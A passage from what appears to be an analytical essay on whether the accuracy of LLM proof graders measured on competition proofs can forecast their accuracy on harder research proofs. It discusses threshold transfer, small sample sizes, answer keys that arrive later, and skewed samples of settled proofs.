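A panel that had answer keys only for the Putnam proofs and used gpt-5-mini with OSVerify would have made a simple forecast of 83% accuracy on the olympiad proofs, where the result was 86%. Encouraged by this, the panel might have forecast about 85% for the research proofs, where the result was 60%. The success of the first forecast would have given the panel no reason to expect the second to be about 25 points too high.

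The order of the graders held up better than their accuracy levels. OSVerify beat voting on all three sets with both LLMs. Training added 19 points on the Putnam proofs but only 4 on the research proofs, perhaps because the training data was mostly competition problems. But even the order may be unreliable with weaker graders. In the UQ study, four different LLMs came first, depending on the grader.

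These results fall short of a hidden-key test because Nie, Ye and colleagues used each collection's keys to set a threshold that kept false rejects within 5%. A panel grading proofs too hard to grade reliably would have to use a threshold set on easier proofs, and its false reject rate might then be much higher or lower than 5%. Nie, Ye and colleagues suggest transferring thresholds from similar problems. They tested thresholds chosen on held-out solutions, but only within the Putnam.

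The research set is also small, with 59 flawed proofs and 35 correct ones, all for the same 20 problems. The standard error on a 60% catch rate is at least 6 points, so only a forecast that missed by 13 points or more would clearly fail. With 35 correct proofs, the 5% limit allows one false reject. A grader that really rejects 10% of correct proofs would stay within that limit about one time in eight, even if its threshold had not been chosen to fit these proofs.

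Two other studies come close to such a test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* measures graders on both competition proofs and research papers, but reports the results separately and does not use accuracy on one to forecast accuracy on the other. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has LLMs grade answers to 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, and warns that agreement among them does not give their error rates. None of these studies estimates grader ability and item difficulty on easier items, forecasts accuracy on harder ones, and then checks the forecast against hidden answer keys. Quite possibly, nobody has yet tested the whole inference this way.

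### Why one success does not guarantee the next

Even if a panel runs the test and its forecast succeeds, its forecasts for harder proofs can remain uncertain. In the earlier example with three accuracy curves, the forecasts for proofs of difficulty 3 were 45%, 51% and 60%. If a grader turns out to be right on 58 of 100 hidden proofs at that difficulty, the panel can probably discard the first curve but can't choose between the other two. At difficulty 5, those two curves give forecasts of 32% and 52%, a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 9 at difficulty 3.

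A second difficulty is that every hidden proof has an answer key, so the test never checks forecasts for proofs that referees can't settle. Repeating the test at several levels helps somewhat. If forecasts miss by 2 points at the first level, 6 at the second and 15 at the third, the panel has good reason to distrust the forecast for the fourth. If they miss by 2 points every time, the panel has some reason for confidence, but only if the proofs keep changing in the same way from one level to the next.

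### Keys that arrive later

Some proofs that nobody can settle today may be settled later. The panel would grade these proofs now, store its verdicts and the predictions of grader accuracy, and score both as answers came in. *OEIS Open* (2026), a set of open conjectures whose solutions Lean can check, points out that using open problems also prevents a solution from leaking into an LLM's training data before somebody finds it. Hiding the answer key to an old olympiad proof achieves little if the grader has already read the marking scheme. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) gets a similar benefit by asking mathematicians for problems whose proofs had never appeared in public. Those proofs are at most eight pages long, so they can't test graders on very long arguments.

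*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was found with Claude in July 2026 and verified by the proof checker Isabelle within a day. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, so every claimed proof of those cases must be flawed. This gives a panel the correct grade for all of those proofs, provided its graders judged them before the announcement. A machine-checked proof that a conjecture is true reveals much less about earlier attempts to prove it, because they may still contain mistakes.

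Later checks have exposed some false accepts. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints it found a mistake that the company's own AI review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, OSVerify found an error that twelve rounds of AI review had missed. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 times. So either each round's chance of catching it was much lower than 50%, or the rounds tended to miss the same errors.

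Such cases can't supply an error rate, because we hear about them only when somebody finds a mistake. The first answers to be settled are also a skewed sample. A referee can reject a proof after finding one bad step but must check every step to confirm it, so early keys from referees tend to be "flawed". According to Liu, within days of its October release OpenAI had revised fourteen manuscripts, in addition to the three it withdrew. Keys from Lean are skewed towards correct proofs, since a failed attempt to formalise a proof usually shows very little. A key based on known errors may also be incomplete. The research papers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* have keys only for errors that their authors disclosed, so a grader that finds a real but undisclosed error is marked down for a false alarm.

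A panel can limit this problem by choosing its sample before any answers arrive and reporting the unsettled proofs along with the settled ones. Suppose it draws 50 proofs at random and a year later has answers for 30, of which a grader judged 24 correctly. The grader's accuracy is 80% on the settled proofs. Its accuracy on all 50 is between 48% and 88%, depending on how many of the other 20 it judged correctly.
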